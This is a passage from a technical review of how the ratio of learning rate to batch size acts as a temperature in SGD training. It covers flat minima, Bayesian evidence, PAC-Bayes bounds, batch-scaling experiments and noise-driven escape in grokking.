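Taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of both sides gives $\operatorname{Tr}(HV)=\tfrac{T}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$. The average loss above the bottom of the bowl is $\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(HV)=\tfrac{T}{4}\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$. For equal noise in $d$ directions this is $d\tau/4$, whatever the curvature. A steeper bowl confines the weights to a smaller region, but each unit of distance raises the loss more, and the two effects cancel.

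Curvature enters only if the noise depends on it. Jastrzębski and colleagues assume that $\Sigma=H$, and obtain

$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\frac{T}{4}\operatorname{Tr}H .$$

At the temperature of the earlier CIFAR-10 example, $T=0.00078$, an average loss of 0.05 corresponds to a trace of 256. Halving the temperature at the same loss doubles the trace to 512. Among runs that reach similar training losses, the higher-temperature ones should therefore end in wider minima. Jastrzębski and colleagues compared runs with similar training losses.

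However, the relation holds within every minimum, so it doesn't determine which one the weights end up in. If the temperature halves while the weights stay in the same minimum, the average loss halves and the trace remains 256. The formula is therefore consistent with cooling leading to a sharper minimum, but also with cooling only lowering the loss.

The assumption $\Sigma=H$ has some theoretical support, because the two matrices nearly agree for a negative log-probability loss close to a minimum where the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones. But Jastrzębski and colleagues also assume that the loss at the minimum is zero, and both assumptions can hold exactly only if $H=0$. If the average of non-negative losses is zero, each example's loss is at its own minimum and has zero gradient, so $\Sigma=0$. The relation makes more sense for the excess loss over a minimum that does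 not fit every example perfectly.

### Bayesian evidence and the Occam factor

For the second step, from width to accuracy on new data, Smith and Le turn to Bayesian model comparison. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that one fixes before seeing any data. The evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the training labels, averaged over all weights in the prior. For a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\rho$ on each weight, and a single minimum $\omega_0$,

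$$\text{evidence}\approx e^{-S(\omega_0)}\prod_i\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\lambda_i}} ,$$

where $S$ is the training loss summed over all examples plus the penalty $\tfrac12\rho\lVert\omega\rVert^2$, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of its Hessian. The first factor rewards a good fit. The second, the Occam factor, is roughly the fraction of the prior range that is consistent with the data. With $\rho=1$, a weight with curvature 100 contributes a factor of 0.1, because only about a tenth of its plausible values would fit. A model that needs finely tuned weights pays for it in evidence, and a flat minimum pays little.

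Smith and Le tested the evidence on logistic regression, a linear classifier, with 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With weak regularisation the model fitted random labels as perfectly as true ones, so training accuracy could not distinguish the two tasks. The evidence did distinguish them, although it too uses only the training data. For random labels it was lower than the evidence for pure guessing at every regularisation strength. For true labels it was higher than for guessing once the regularisation was strong enough, and it peaked at the strength that gave the lowest test loss. These results are good support for using the evidence to predict generalisation in a model with a single minimum. Smith and Le could not compute the evidence for deep networks, so they relied on the analogy.

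At the right temperature, a Langevin diffusion samples from the posterior, the distribution over weights that combines the prior with the data. If $C$ includes the penalty, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-NC}$, which is the Gibbs distribution at $\tau=2/N$. At this value of $\tau$, the diffusion visits each minimum in proportion to its share of the evidence. Smith and Le propose that SGD behaves similarly, with the gradient favouring deep minima and the noise favouring broad ones, so some intermediate noise scale should give the best test accuracy. They saw no difference between small and large batches in linear models, which have no sharp minima to avoid. They concede that minibatch noise is neither equal in all directions nor constant, but cite Keskar and colleagues' observation that it still steers SGD away from sharp minima.

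With 50,000 examples, a noise strength of $2/N$ is just 0.00004. At that strength, a tenfold advantage in width offsets an average loss that is higher by only $\ln(10)/50{,}000$, or about 0.00005. In the example with two minima, almost all of the posterior probability would lie in the sharp one. The Bayesian posterior therefore favours width, but at its natural temperature the effect is small unless it adds up over many directions.

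### SGD as an approximate posterior sampler

Mandt and colleagues ask which temperature brings SGD's own long-run distribution closest to the posterior. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. Near a single minimum both distributions are Gaussian, and the cloud's covariance $V$ is proportional to $T$. Up to constants, the divergence is then

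$$\frac{N\,T}{4}\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma-\frac{d}{2}\ln T ,\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad T^{*}=\frac{2}{N}\cdot\frac{d}{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma}.$$

The first term penalises a cloud that extends into regions of high loss, and the second penalises one that is too narrow. If the noise is equal in all directions, $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma=d\sigma^2$ and the result is again $\tau=2/N$. If $N=50{,}000$ and the gradients have an average variance of 1 per weight, $T^{*}$ is 0.00004, about a twentieth of the temperature in the CIFAR-10 example. With an average variance of 0.05, the two temperatures would be nearly equal. So whether a given SGD run is too hot or too cold to be a good posterior sampler depends on the variance of the gradients as well as on $\epsilon/B$.

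Even at $T^{*}$, the match is exact only when the noise is equal in every direction. Otherwise the cloud of weights has the wrong shape. Mandt and colleagues correct the shape by multiplying each step by the inverse of the gradient covariance. In their tests on linear regression, the measured spread of the weights agreed closely with the equation for $V$.

The calculation assumes small steps, a quadratic loss, and Gaussian noise with a constant, full-rank covariance. Mandt and colleagues expect these conditions to fail during the early search for a minimum, and in large networks the covariance never has full rank. Their theory describes how SGD moves around within a minimum it has already found. That could matter for prediction, since averaging over a posterior often helps, but the theory doesn't explain why small batches would find a better minimum.

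### The wait for equilibrium

The Gibbs distribution is the distribution of the weights after unlimited time. Shi and colleagues show that, on a loss surface with several minima, the diffusion approaches this distribution at a rate proportional to $e^{-2h/\tau}$, where $h$ depends only on the surface and acts as the height of a barrier between minima. For a single convex bowl the rate does not depend on $\tau$, so the slow convergence comes entirely from crossing barriers.

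If $h=0.5$ and we ignore the constant in front, the wait at $\tau=0.1$ is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000 units of SDE time, which is roughly 560 epochs in the CIFAR-10 example. At $\tau=0.01$ it is $e^{100}$ units, so no training run would come close to equilibrium. Jastrzębski and colleagues call the equilibrium assumptions "too restrictive" to carry over directly to practical training.

Raising the temperature shortens the wait to cross a barrier but increases the average excess loss. Ohzeki (2026), in *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics*, combines the two limits. Crossing a barrier of height $h$ within a time $t$ requires a noise strength $\tau$ of at least about $2h/\ln t$, again ignoring constants. Keeping the average excess loss in $d$ directions below a tolerance $c$ requires $\tau$ to be at most $4c/d$. For $h=0.5$ and a run of 200 epochs, or 7,800 time units, the first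 condition is $\tau\ge0.11$. For 100 directions and a tolerance of 0.05, the second is $\tau\le0.002$. No constant temperature meets both, but a schedule can if it starts at a high temperature and then cools by lowering the learning rate or raising the batch size. Both Ohzeki and Shi and colleagues interpret learning-rate decay this way.

This makes the argument depend on escape during the hot phase, which weakens it somewhat. In a strict Langevin diffusion, the exponent of the escape time depends on the height of the barrier but not on curvature, which affects only the constant in front. A sharp minimum behind a high barrier is therefore harder to leave than a flat one behind a low barrier, unless the noise is stronger in steep directions.

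### Unequal noise and circulating motion

Noise that differs between directions changes the long-run distribution itself. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, write it as

$$p(\omega)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\,\Phi(\omega)}{T}\Big)$$

and show that the potential $\Phi$ matches the training loss only if the noise is equal in all directions and at all points. In general the most likely weights are minima of $\Phi$, and these need not be minima of the loss. The case $\Sigma=H$ is a simple illustration. Inside a bowl the cloud is then perfectly round, with variance $T/2$ in every direction, and $\Phi$ is $\tfrac12\lVert\omega\rVert^2$ however steep or flat the bowl is. If the noise also varies from place to place, it causes a drift of its own towards quieter regions.

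In small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Chaudhari and Soatto found that the gradient noise was far from equal across directions. The gradient covariance had a rank of only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, and its spectrum hardly changed between 20% and 100% of training.

Unequal noise may also make the weights circulate. In equilibrium, the weights move between any two regions equally often in each direction. Chaudhari and Soatto argue that SGD instead follows closed loops, like water in a stirred cup, which keeps moving while its density stays constant. Their derivation assumes that the circulating part of the motion has no sources or sinks. Even with unequal noise, the weights do not circulate in a quadratic bowl if the noise and the Hessian have the same principal directions.

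To look for loops, they trained a small fully connected network on 7×7-pixel versions of the MNIST digits for 100,000 epochs and recorded the weights after each one. Changes in the weights had slow periodic components, and the weights stayed correlated over long stretches, which independent random steps would not produce. This is evidence against the simplest picture, in which the weights jitter randomly around a minimum. It is weaker evidence for closed loops, because a weight in a nearly flat direction also stays correlated with its earlier values for a long time.

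Temperature still matters in this theory. Chaudhari and Soatto show that SGD in effect minimises the average of $\Phi$ minus $T/2$ times the entropy, a measure of how widely the distribution spreads, and they derive that $\Phi$ does not depend on $T$. They therefore also recommend scaling the learning rate with the batch size. They further suggest that motion out of equilibrium makes networks generalise, but their evidence is only that both this motion and generalisation are more pronounced at high $\epsilon/B$.

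Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) note in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that the Gibbs distribution remains valid under unequal noise in one special case, where the noise covariance is fixed and has full rank and the same matrix also multiplies the gradient in the drift. SGD doesn't fit this case, because $\Sigma$ shapes its noise but doesn't multiply its gradient.

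### One function at sharp and flat points

A different objection to the step from width to generalisation builds on the rescaling problem with raw curvature. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) multiply the weights of one layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and divide those of the next layer by $\alpha$. These changes cancel in the output because ReLU activations leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

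The smallest example is a network with two weights that predicts $w_2\max(w_1x,0)$. With one training example, $x=1$ and $y=1$, the loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ for positive weights. Every point with $w_1w_2=1$ is a minimum, and the largest curvature there is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$, although the network computes the same function at both points. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, rescaling the weights like this can make the largest curvature at any minimum with a non-zero Hessian arbitrarily large. They also show that measuring flatness by volume doesn't avoid the problem, because the connected region of nearly equal loss around every such minimum has infinite volume.

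This also affects the Gibbs argument. Along the valley $w_1w_2=1$, a Langevin diffusion spends about seven times as long near a stretch of valley at $(1,1)$ as near an equally long one at $(10,\,0.1)$, because the valley is seven times wider there. Here, the preference for width does not improve performance on new data. Some of the flatness that temperature produces in real networks could likewise have no effect on generalisation.

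Smith and Le reply that rescaling the weights does not change the evidence, because the prior must be rescaled too, or else the model has changed. The two changes cancel in the Occam factor, which contains only the ratios $\rho/\lambda_i$. The reply is correct for the exact evidence, which is an integral over all weights and does not depend on how they are parameterised. It is less helpful in practice because, as Smith and Le mention, some other reparameterisations do change the approximate formula with the Hessian. Rescaling also still changes raw curvature, which is what most experiments measure. Jastrzębski and colleagues answer on empirical grounds that sharp minima with good predictions may exist, but SGD does not tend to find them. This is a reasonable defence of a correlation between flatness and accuracy, but it does not show that flatness is the cause. *Why flatness does and does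 not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling neuron by neuron can still change flatness measures, and calls the general problem unsolved.

### A bound that holds at any time

The most direct mathematical support for temperature needs neither equilibrium nor flatness. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, study the strict Langevin diffusion with noise strength $\tau$, in two versions. In one, the weights stay inside a box, reflect off its walls and start from a uniform distribution. In the other, they start from a Gaussian distribution, and weight decay pulls them back with a strength that matches it. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training examples, at any time during training,

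$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{test error}-\text{training error}\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\bar C_0+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},\qquad \beta=\frac{2}{\tau}.$$

Here $\bar C_0$ is the average training loss at the random starting weights, and the expectation is over the starting weights and the noise. The number of weights, the training time and the size of the gradients do not appear in the bound.

The proof starts from a version of the second law of thermodynamics, which states that the KL divergence from a process's current distribution to its long-run distribution never increases. Here the long-run distribution is the starting distribution times $e^{-\beta C}$, up to normalisation, so the divergence between the current distribution and the starting one stays below $\beta\bar C_0$, however long training lasts. PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory, shows that training error and test error cannot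 differ much if the distribution of the trained weights stays close to one fixed before seeing the data, such as the starting one. Noise helps because it stops the weights from concentrating on a tiny region that suits only the training set.

How much the bound promises depends on the temperature. Take 50,000 examples, ten classes, a starting loss of 2.3 (that of even guessing) and $\delta=0.01$:

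| $\beta$ | $\tau$ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 0.00004 | 1.07 |
| $N/10$ | 0.0004 | 0.34 |
| $N/100$ | 0.004 | 0.11 |

The bound is vacuous at the posterior temperature, $\tau=2/N$, because an error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway. Harel and colleagues obtained meaningful values in small two-class experiments on versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN and on a parity problem. Training error plus the bound was below 0.5, the error rate of guessing, though they describe the bounds as not very tight.

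The theorem bounds the gap between training and test error, but a smaller gap does not necessarily mean lower test error, because more noise can close the gap simply by making training error worse. With random labels, this is the only way to close it, since no method can predict them. Harel and colleagues write that their work "does not imply that higher noise improves the test error". A complete explanation would also have to show that training error stays low at the temperatures where the bound is useful. Harel and colleagues find such a range in a linear regression example, with $\beta$ much larger than the number of weights and much smaller than $N$, but no such range exists for a network with more weights than examples.

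Tsipory and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, bound the training loss of deep networks with smooth activations. For very wide networks, the expected loss falls exponentially fast to a floor. One term in that floor is of order $N/\beta$ or larger, so the floor is low only when $\beta$ is well above $N$, which conflicts with the $\beta$ well below $N$ needed for a small generalisation gap. Unless the constants are favourable, the two theorems together do not guarantee low test error.

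The bound of Harel and colleagues does not cover SGD either. Their general theorem applies to any process whose rule is fixed over time and depends only on the current state, including one with discrete steps, but it requires a known long-run distribution of the Gibbs type with a bounded potential. That distribution is hard to find for the SDE with SGD's own noise covariance. Because this noise has low rank, the weights may also collapse onto a lower-dimensional surface, where the divergence in the bound can become infinite. Finite steps change the long-run distribution again, and the error terms from approximating it usually make such bounds useless. Harel and colleagues leave the extensions to SGD's noise and to finite steps open.

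## Experiments that hold the learning-rate-to-batch-size ratio fixed

The simplest way to test the role of temperature is to multiply the learning rate $\epsilon$ and the batch size $B$ by the same factor and check whether anything else changes. If temperature also determines test accuracy, accuracy should peak at the same value of $\epsilon/B$ whether one varies $\epsilon$ or $B$.

### Equal ratios and equal learning curves

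Jastrzębski and colleagues trained VGG11, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=0.001$ and $B=128$, and again with $\epsilon=0.005$ and $B=640$. Both settings give $T\approx0.0000078$, and the two learning curves nearly coincided when plotted against epochs. The curves also nearly coincided for two runs in which the ratio changed over time. One run cycled the batch size between 128 and 640 at a fixed learning rate, and the other cycled the learning rate between 0.001 and 0.005 at a fixed batch size. In further runs that started from a batch size of 50, raising $\epsilon$ in proportion to $B$ reproduced the small-batch curve more closely than raising it in proportion to $\sqrt B$, the rule Hoffer and colleagues had proposed.

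Park and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST at nine batch sizes from 12 to 192 and a range of learning rates, with 20 runs for each combination. Test accuracy depended on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio, $\epsilon/B$. This is the cleanest support for the strong claim, although MNIST is an easy dataset and the batches were fairly small.

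Most training runs lower the learning rate in stages, which also lowers the temperature. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, asked whether the learning rate or the temperature has to fall. They trained a Wide-ResNet, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and multiplied $B$ by five wherever the usual schedule divides $\epsilon$ by five.

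Batch normalisation complicated these experiments. It rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the batch, so each example's gradient depends on the rest of the batch, and changing $B$ changes the network's behaviour as well as the noise. The researchers therefore computed these statistics over groups fixed at 128 examples, a method called ghost batch normalisation.

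The table shows four schedules with the same number of epochs and initial temperature, $T_m=0.0078$. The last three stop raising the batch size $B$ at 5,120 and lower the learning rate instead.

| Schedule | Initial $\epsilon$ | Momentum $m$ | Initial $B$ | Updates | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower $\epsilon$ in stages | 0.1 | 0.9 | 128 | about 80,000 | 94.3% |
| Raise $B$ in stages | 0.1 | 0.9 | 128 | about 29,000 | 94.2% |
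| Raise $B$, larger initial $\epsilon$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 640 | under 6,500 | 94.2% |
| Raise $B$, larger initial $\epsilon$ and $m$ | 0.5 | 0.98 | 3,200 | under 2,500 | 93.5% |

The first three schedules reached accuracies within 0.1 points of each other, even though the third needed less than a tenth as many updates as the first. On ImageNet, raising the batch from 8,192 to 81,920 at the first stage gave final accuracies of 78.1% and 76.8% in two runs, against 78.7% and 77.8% for the usual schedule. The difference between the two schedules is about as large as the difference between repeated runs of the same schedule.

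The exchange also worked for Adam, which is puzzling because, under the square-root rule for Adam, dividing the learning rate by five corresponds to a batch 25 times as large. A batch only five times as large gave almost the same curve. Test accuracy late in training may not be very sensitive to the amount of cooling. With plain SGD, the researchers saw no clear benefit from cooling after the first stage. The experiment is good evidence that a falling learning rate is unnecessary, but it tests the ratio less precisely than the matching curves suggest.

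Equal temperature did not always give equal accuracy. In the last row of the table, the higher momentum lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the slow build-up of the velocity, which loses about $B/\big(N(1-m)\big)$ epochs of progress. That is 0.03 epochs for the first schedule but 3.2 for the last. The velocity also adapts more slowly whenever the noise changes.

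Large learning rates also reduced accuracy. When the researchers raised $\epsilon$ and $B$ together from the start, accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to fall above $\epsilon\approx0.4$. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 76.1% when the batch grew from 8,192 to 16,384 after 30 epochs, but only 75.0% when both the batch and the initial learning rate were twice as large from the beginning. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw a similar drop, which began at lower values when the training set was smaller.

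### A temperature with the best test accuracy

Matching curves show that two runs behave alike, but they don't show that noise helps. Smith and Le looked for a benefit in a deliberately small case, training a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 MNIST images. They used a fixed learning rate of 1.0 and no regularisation, and trained for 10,000 steps at batch sizes from 1 to 1,000. The network failed to train with batches below about 10. Above that, test accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as the batch size approached the full training set.

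They then repeated the search at other learning rates, taking $10{,}000/\epsilon$ steps so that every run covered the same SDE time. The best batch size grew in proportion to $\epsilon$ across two orders of magnitude, so the best ratio stayed the same. The height of the peak hardly changed until $\epsilon$ reached about 3, when it began to drop. With momentum, the best batch size grew roughly as $1/(1-m)$, as the formula for $T_m$ implies.

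At $\epsilon=1$, the best batch size grew in proportion to the training set size $N$ once the training set had more than about 20,000 images. The best value of Smith and Le's noise scale, $\epsilon N/B$, therefore stayed constant, while the best $T$ fell in proportion to $1/N$. The temperature of the Bayesian posterior, $2/N$ for equal noise, also falls in proportion to $1/N$. This agreement is encouraging for their Bayesian argument, but it doesn't show that SGD samples from the posterior.

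Park and colleagues extended the search to fully connected networks, convolutional networks and Wide-ResNets of many widths, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They held $\epsilon$ constant throughout each run and trained 20 networks at each setting. For each width, they searched for the best batch size at a fixed learning rate and, separately, for the best learning rate at a fixed batch size. In networks without batch normalisation, the two searches gave nearly the same best noise scale and accuracy. This suggests that neither batch size nor learning rate had its own effect on accuracy in this range.

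Comparing widths requires some care, because the same learning rate has a larger relative effect on smaller weights. Park and colleagues therefore divide the noise scale by the variance of the initial weights, apart from constants. The best value of this normalised noise scale was proportional to the width $w$ of the network. What that means for $\epsilon/B$ depends on how one writes the network down:

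- In the standard form, the variance of the initial weights falls as $1/w$, and the best $\epsilon/B$ is the same at every width.
- In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) form, the initial weights have the same variance at every width and the network scales down its signals instead. The best $\epsilon/B$ then grows in proportion to $w$.

The best temperature therefore depends on the network, its parameterisation and the amount of training data, so one can't use the same value in another setting without converting it.

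Test accuracy usually rose slowly up to the best noise scale and fell quickly beyond it. Wider networks did better mainly because their accuracy began to fall only at higher noise scales. Below the optimum, networks of different widths had very similar accuracy at the same noise scale. With batch normalisation, the pattern still held in Wide-ResNets but was much weaker in the simpler convolutional networks.

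A later paper, *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging* (Gomez-Uribe, 2022), reported less tidy results. Gomez-Uribe trained a ResNet with 2.8 million weights on CIFAR-10 until the training and test results settled. For each random seed, he pooled all 60,000 images and split them again into training and test sets, so that the results didn't depend on one split. He then plotted runs with many learning rates and batch sizes against $\epsilon/B$.

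With momentum and a cosine learning-rate schedule, runs with different batch sizes gave closely matching results at the same temperature, and both test loss and test accuracy were best near $\epsilon/B=0.0002$. Results also matched across batch sizes with the cosine schedule and no momentum. With plain SGD at a constant learning rate, there still seemed to be a best temperature, but closer inspection showed that it "might be batch dependent", with a higher optimum for smaller batches. Gomez-Uribe suggests that the diffusion approximation may fail at different temperatures for different batch sizes. This is plausible, since at the same temperature a run with eight times the batch size uses eight times the learning rate.

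With momentum and no schedule, the test results for different batch sizes did not fall on a single curve in $\epsilon/B$ at all, and raising the temperature made them worse even when it was low. The training loss in the same runs still followed a fairly smooth curve in $\epsilon/B$, so the ratio summarised how well these networks fitted their training data but not how well they generalised. Park and colleagues also used momentum of 0.9 and a constant learning rate, but their results did fall on a single curve. Their main experiments had no batch normalisation, which ResNets normally include, and this may account for some of the difference.

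### The objection from tuning and compute

These experiments don't settle whether small batches still have an advantage when large batches are well tuned and get as many updates. Hoffer and colleagues and Shallue and colleagues attributed much of the apparent benefit to unequal numbers of updates and poor tuning. If they were right, temperature would have little left to explain. Smith and colleagues (2020) report that Shallue and colleagues also doubted that any single scaling rule is reliable across architectures.

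Smith and colleagues replied with an experiment that used the same number of updates at every batch size and searched for the best learning rate separately at each one. They trained the same type of Wide-ResNet as in the 2017 experiment on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates, with momentum and ghost batch normalisation over groups of 64. They held the learning rate constant for the first half of training and then halved it at regular intervals. For every learning rate on the grid, they trained 15 networks and averaged the results of the best 12. The last column of the table gives the best value of $\epsilon/(1-m)$ divided by the batch size.

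| Batch size | Epochs | Best test accuracy | Final training loss | Best $\epsilon/(1-m)$ | Temperature $T_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 | 4 | 0.0156 |
| 512 | 100 | 94.2% | 0.171 | 4 | 0.0078 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 94.5% | 0.107 | 8 | 0.0078 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 | 8 | 0.0039 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 94.7% | 0.025 | 16 | 0.0039 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 | 4 | 0.0005 |
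| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 | 32 | 0.0020 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 | 32 | 0.0010 |

When the batch size rose from 2,048 to 16,384, test accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.5%, although the final training loss fell to a third of its value. Too few updates or poor optimisation therefore cannot explain the drop in accuracy. Overtraining is also unlikely to explain it, because shorter runs at 16,384 did no better. Even at 32,768, where accuracy was five points lower, the training loss was below its value at 2,048.

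The table also supports part of the objection. Larger batches did better up to a size of 2,048, and even a batch size of 8,192 was only 0.3 points worse. Unequal numbers of updates or poor tuning could therefore explain much of the disadvantage that earlier studies found at moderate batch sizes.

Accuracy does not track temperature across these runs, however. The run with $B=8{,}192$ reached 94.6% at a temperature of 0.0005, while the run with $B=16{,}384$ reached only 92.5% at a temperature four times as high. Smith and colleagues do not expect the SDE to hold at such large batches, where curvature rather than noise limits the learning rate. That defence is reasonable, but it means the comparison mainly supports the weak claim that small batches help. The size of the accuracy drop at very large batches does not follow from $\epsilon/B$.

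They repeated the comparison on other networks. The table below compares a smaller batch with a larger one trained for the same number of updates that reached a lower average training loss or error. The LSTMs are recurrent networks trained on text from the Penn Treebank, and perplexity measures how badly they predict the next word. Autoencoders learn to compress and reconstruct images.

| Network and dataset | Updates | Batch sizes | Test result, smaller batch | Test result, larger batch |
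|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 156,250 | 128 and 1,024 | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 9,765 | 2,048 and 8,192 | 80.2% | 78.1% |
| Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 156,250 | 128 and 1,024 | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 16,560 | 64 and 256 | perplexity 81.7 | perplexity 92.2 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 156,250 | 64 and 1,024 | error 2.91 | error 2.96 |

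The smaller batch did better every time, though only slightly for the autoencoder. The LSTM didn't obey the linear scaling rule, so small batches can evidently help even where $\epsilon/B$ doesn't capture the combined effect of learning rate and batch size. When Smith and colleagues trained the LSTM for a fixed 40 epochs, its best learning rate grew with $\sqrt B$ at small batch sizes. They point out that consecutive batches of text are not independent, whereas the derivation assumes they are.

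According to the 2020 paper, Shallue and colleagues saw large batches do worse on the test set with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but argued that more explicit regularisation could reduce the gap. An earlier experiment by Smith and Le supports this argument. Adding a penalty on large weights to their small MNIST network considerably reduced the gap between small-batch and full-batch training. The regularised full-batch network had slightly lower test accuracy than the unregularised small-batch one, but also a lower test loss.

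Other regularisers had less effect on how much accuracy depended on noise. Park and colleagues trained Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images), dropout (switching off random units during training) and label smoothing (softening the target labels). Accuracy rose a good deal but still depended strongly on the noise scale. The Wide-ResNets in the 2020 comparison also had augmentation and a penalty on large weights, and the gap at very large batches remained. In the usual amounts, regularisation can replace only some of the benefit of small batches.

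The 2020 result also has limits. The researchers chose learning rates by test accuracy, which makes the absolute figures somewhat optimistic, though they did so at every batch size. They used only one family of learning-rate schedules and acknowledge that others might work as well without following the same pattern.

### Longer training and the best learning rate

If noise only hindered optimisation, longer runs should favour lower learning rates, because small steps would have more time to make progress and would leave less noise at the end. Smith and colleagues tested this by fixing the batch size at 64 and training the CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet for between 50 and 6,400 epochs. At each length they looked for the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss and, separately, the one that gave the highest test accuracy.

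As training became 128 times longer, the best learning rate for the training loss fell by a factor of 16. The best learning rate for test accuracy fell only by a factor of two, and without batch normalisation it did not change. With batch normalisation, accuracy levelled off after about 800 epochs, so a lack of training time cannot explain why high learning rates remained best. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal temperature, which doesn't depend on training time.

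In that experiment the final learning rate was a fixed fraction of the initial one, so they tuned the two separately in further runs to find out which mattered. The best initial learning rate for test accuracy was constant for runs longer than 400 epochs, while the best final learning rate fell quickly as training became longer. The best settings for test accuracy started at a higher temperature and ended at a lower one than the best settings for training loss. If there is an optimal temperature, it therefore applies to the early part of training. This fits poorly with the idea that SGD settles into a long-run distribution at its final temperature, because then the early temperature should not matter.

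The LSTM gave a similar result, but the autoencoder showed the reverse. With longer training, its best learning rate for test error fell, while its best learning rate for training error stayed the same. A high learning rate made the autoencoder overfit before the first reduction in the learning rate, so stopping early mattered more than noise.

Because the batch size was always 64, the experiment cannot distinguish an optimal temperature from an optimal learning rate. A benefit that came purely from longer steps would produce the same curves. The evidence for an optimal temperature comes from the other studies, in which the best learning rate was proportional to the batch size.

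### Flat minima and the reason noise helps

The experiments make a good case that small batches improve generalisation in many image classifiers, and that $\epsilon/B$ summarises the effect well when the learning rate $\epsilon$ and batch size $B$ are both moderate. In that range, they also count against explanations that depend on only one of the two. They are much less informative about the cause, because the bias from finite steps would produce the same results when batches are small. Park and colleagues wrote in 2019, "Why SGD noise enhances final performance remains a mystery".

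Jastrzębski and colleagues investigated whether the shape of the minima was the cause. They trained a four-layer network with batch normalisation on Fashion-MNIST for 300 epochs, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. They kept only the networks that classified nearly all their training images correctly. As $\epsilon/B$ rose, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell and accuracy on held-out images improved. Networks with the same ratio had similar accuracy.

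They saw the same association in a comparison of schedules for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, with settings tuned for each schedule:

| Schedule | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 19.46 | 0.056 | 88.17% |
| Learning rate switches between two values | 10.96 | 0.054 | 90.23% |
| Batch size switches between two values | 9.04 | 0.057 | 90.24% |

Both switching schedules ended in flatter regions and gained two points of accuracy at nearly the same training loss. Switching the batch size worked as well as switching the learning rate, so the gain doesn't depend on changing the step length.

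These results agree with the theory that noise leads to wide minima, but something else could cause both flatness and accuracy. Batch normalisation also complicates the comparison, because multiplying the weights in front of a batch-normalisation layer by ten leaves the network's output essentially unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by 100. Noisier training may have produced larger weights, which would lower the measured curvature without improving the network.

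Another of their experiments controls more directly for how well the networks fit the data. They replaced 25% or 50% of the labels in MNIST with random ones and trained until the network reproduced at least 99.9% of the random labels. Among these networks, those trained at higher $\epsilon/B$ did better on validation data. It made no difference whether the extra noise came from smaller batches or higher learning rates. Noise, or something that varies with it, therefore affects which of many nearly perfect fits training reaches, as well as whether the network memorises random labels.

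### Escape times and delayed generalisation

If noise helps by carrying the weights over barriers, the average escape time should grow roughly as $e^{2h/\tau}$, where $h$ is the barrier height and $\tau$ is the noise strength, as it does in a strict Langevin diffusion. The logarithm of the average escape time should then increase linearly with $1/\tau$. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this law as an explanation of grokking, in which test performance improves abruptly long after training seems to have stalled.

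One experiment used a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and a task with two features to learn. A strong penalty on large weights made the network lose one feature. Relaxing the penalty made the solution with both features the better one, but a barrier in the loss kept the network trapped. A network with random initial weights learned both features in about 10 epochs, while a trapped one took about 5,500 and then improved suddenly.

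To test the escape law, they used five learning rates $\epsilon$ from 0.0005 to 0.005 and averaged the escape time over 50 runs at each. The straight-line fit had $R^2=0.991$. The batch size was 64 throughout, so the experiment tests how escape depends on $\epsilon$, not on the ratio. A lower learning rate also slows all movement, with or without noise. If the escape time in epochs were just proportional to $1/\epsilon$, the same straight-line fit at these five learning rates would still have an $R^2$ of 0.91. The measured fit is better than that, but it is weaker evidence for the escape law than it first appears.

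The barrier height doesn't match either. The slope of the line implies 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated from the loss. They attribute the difference to the many directions around the escape route. But in their formula the correction for these directions is proportional to temperature, so it shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

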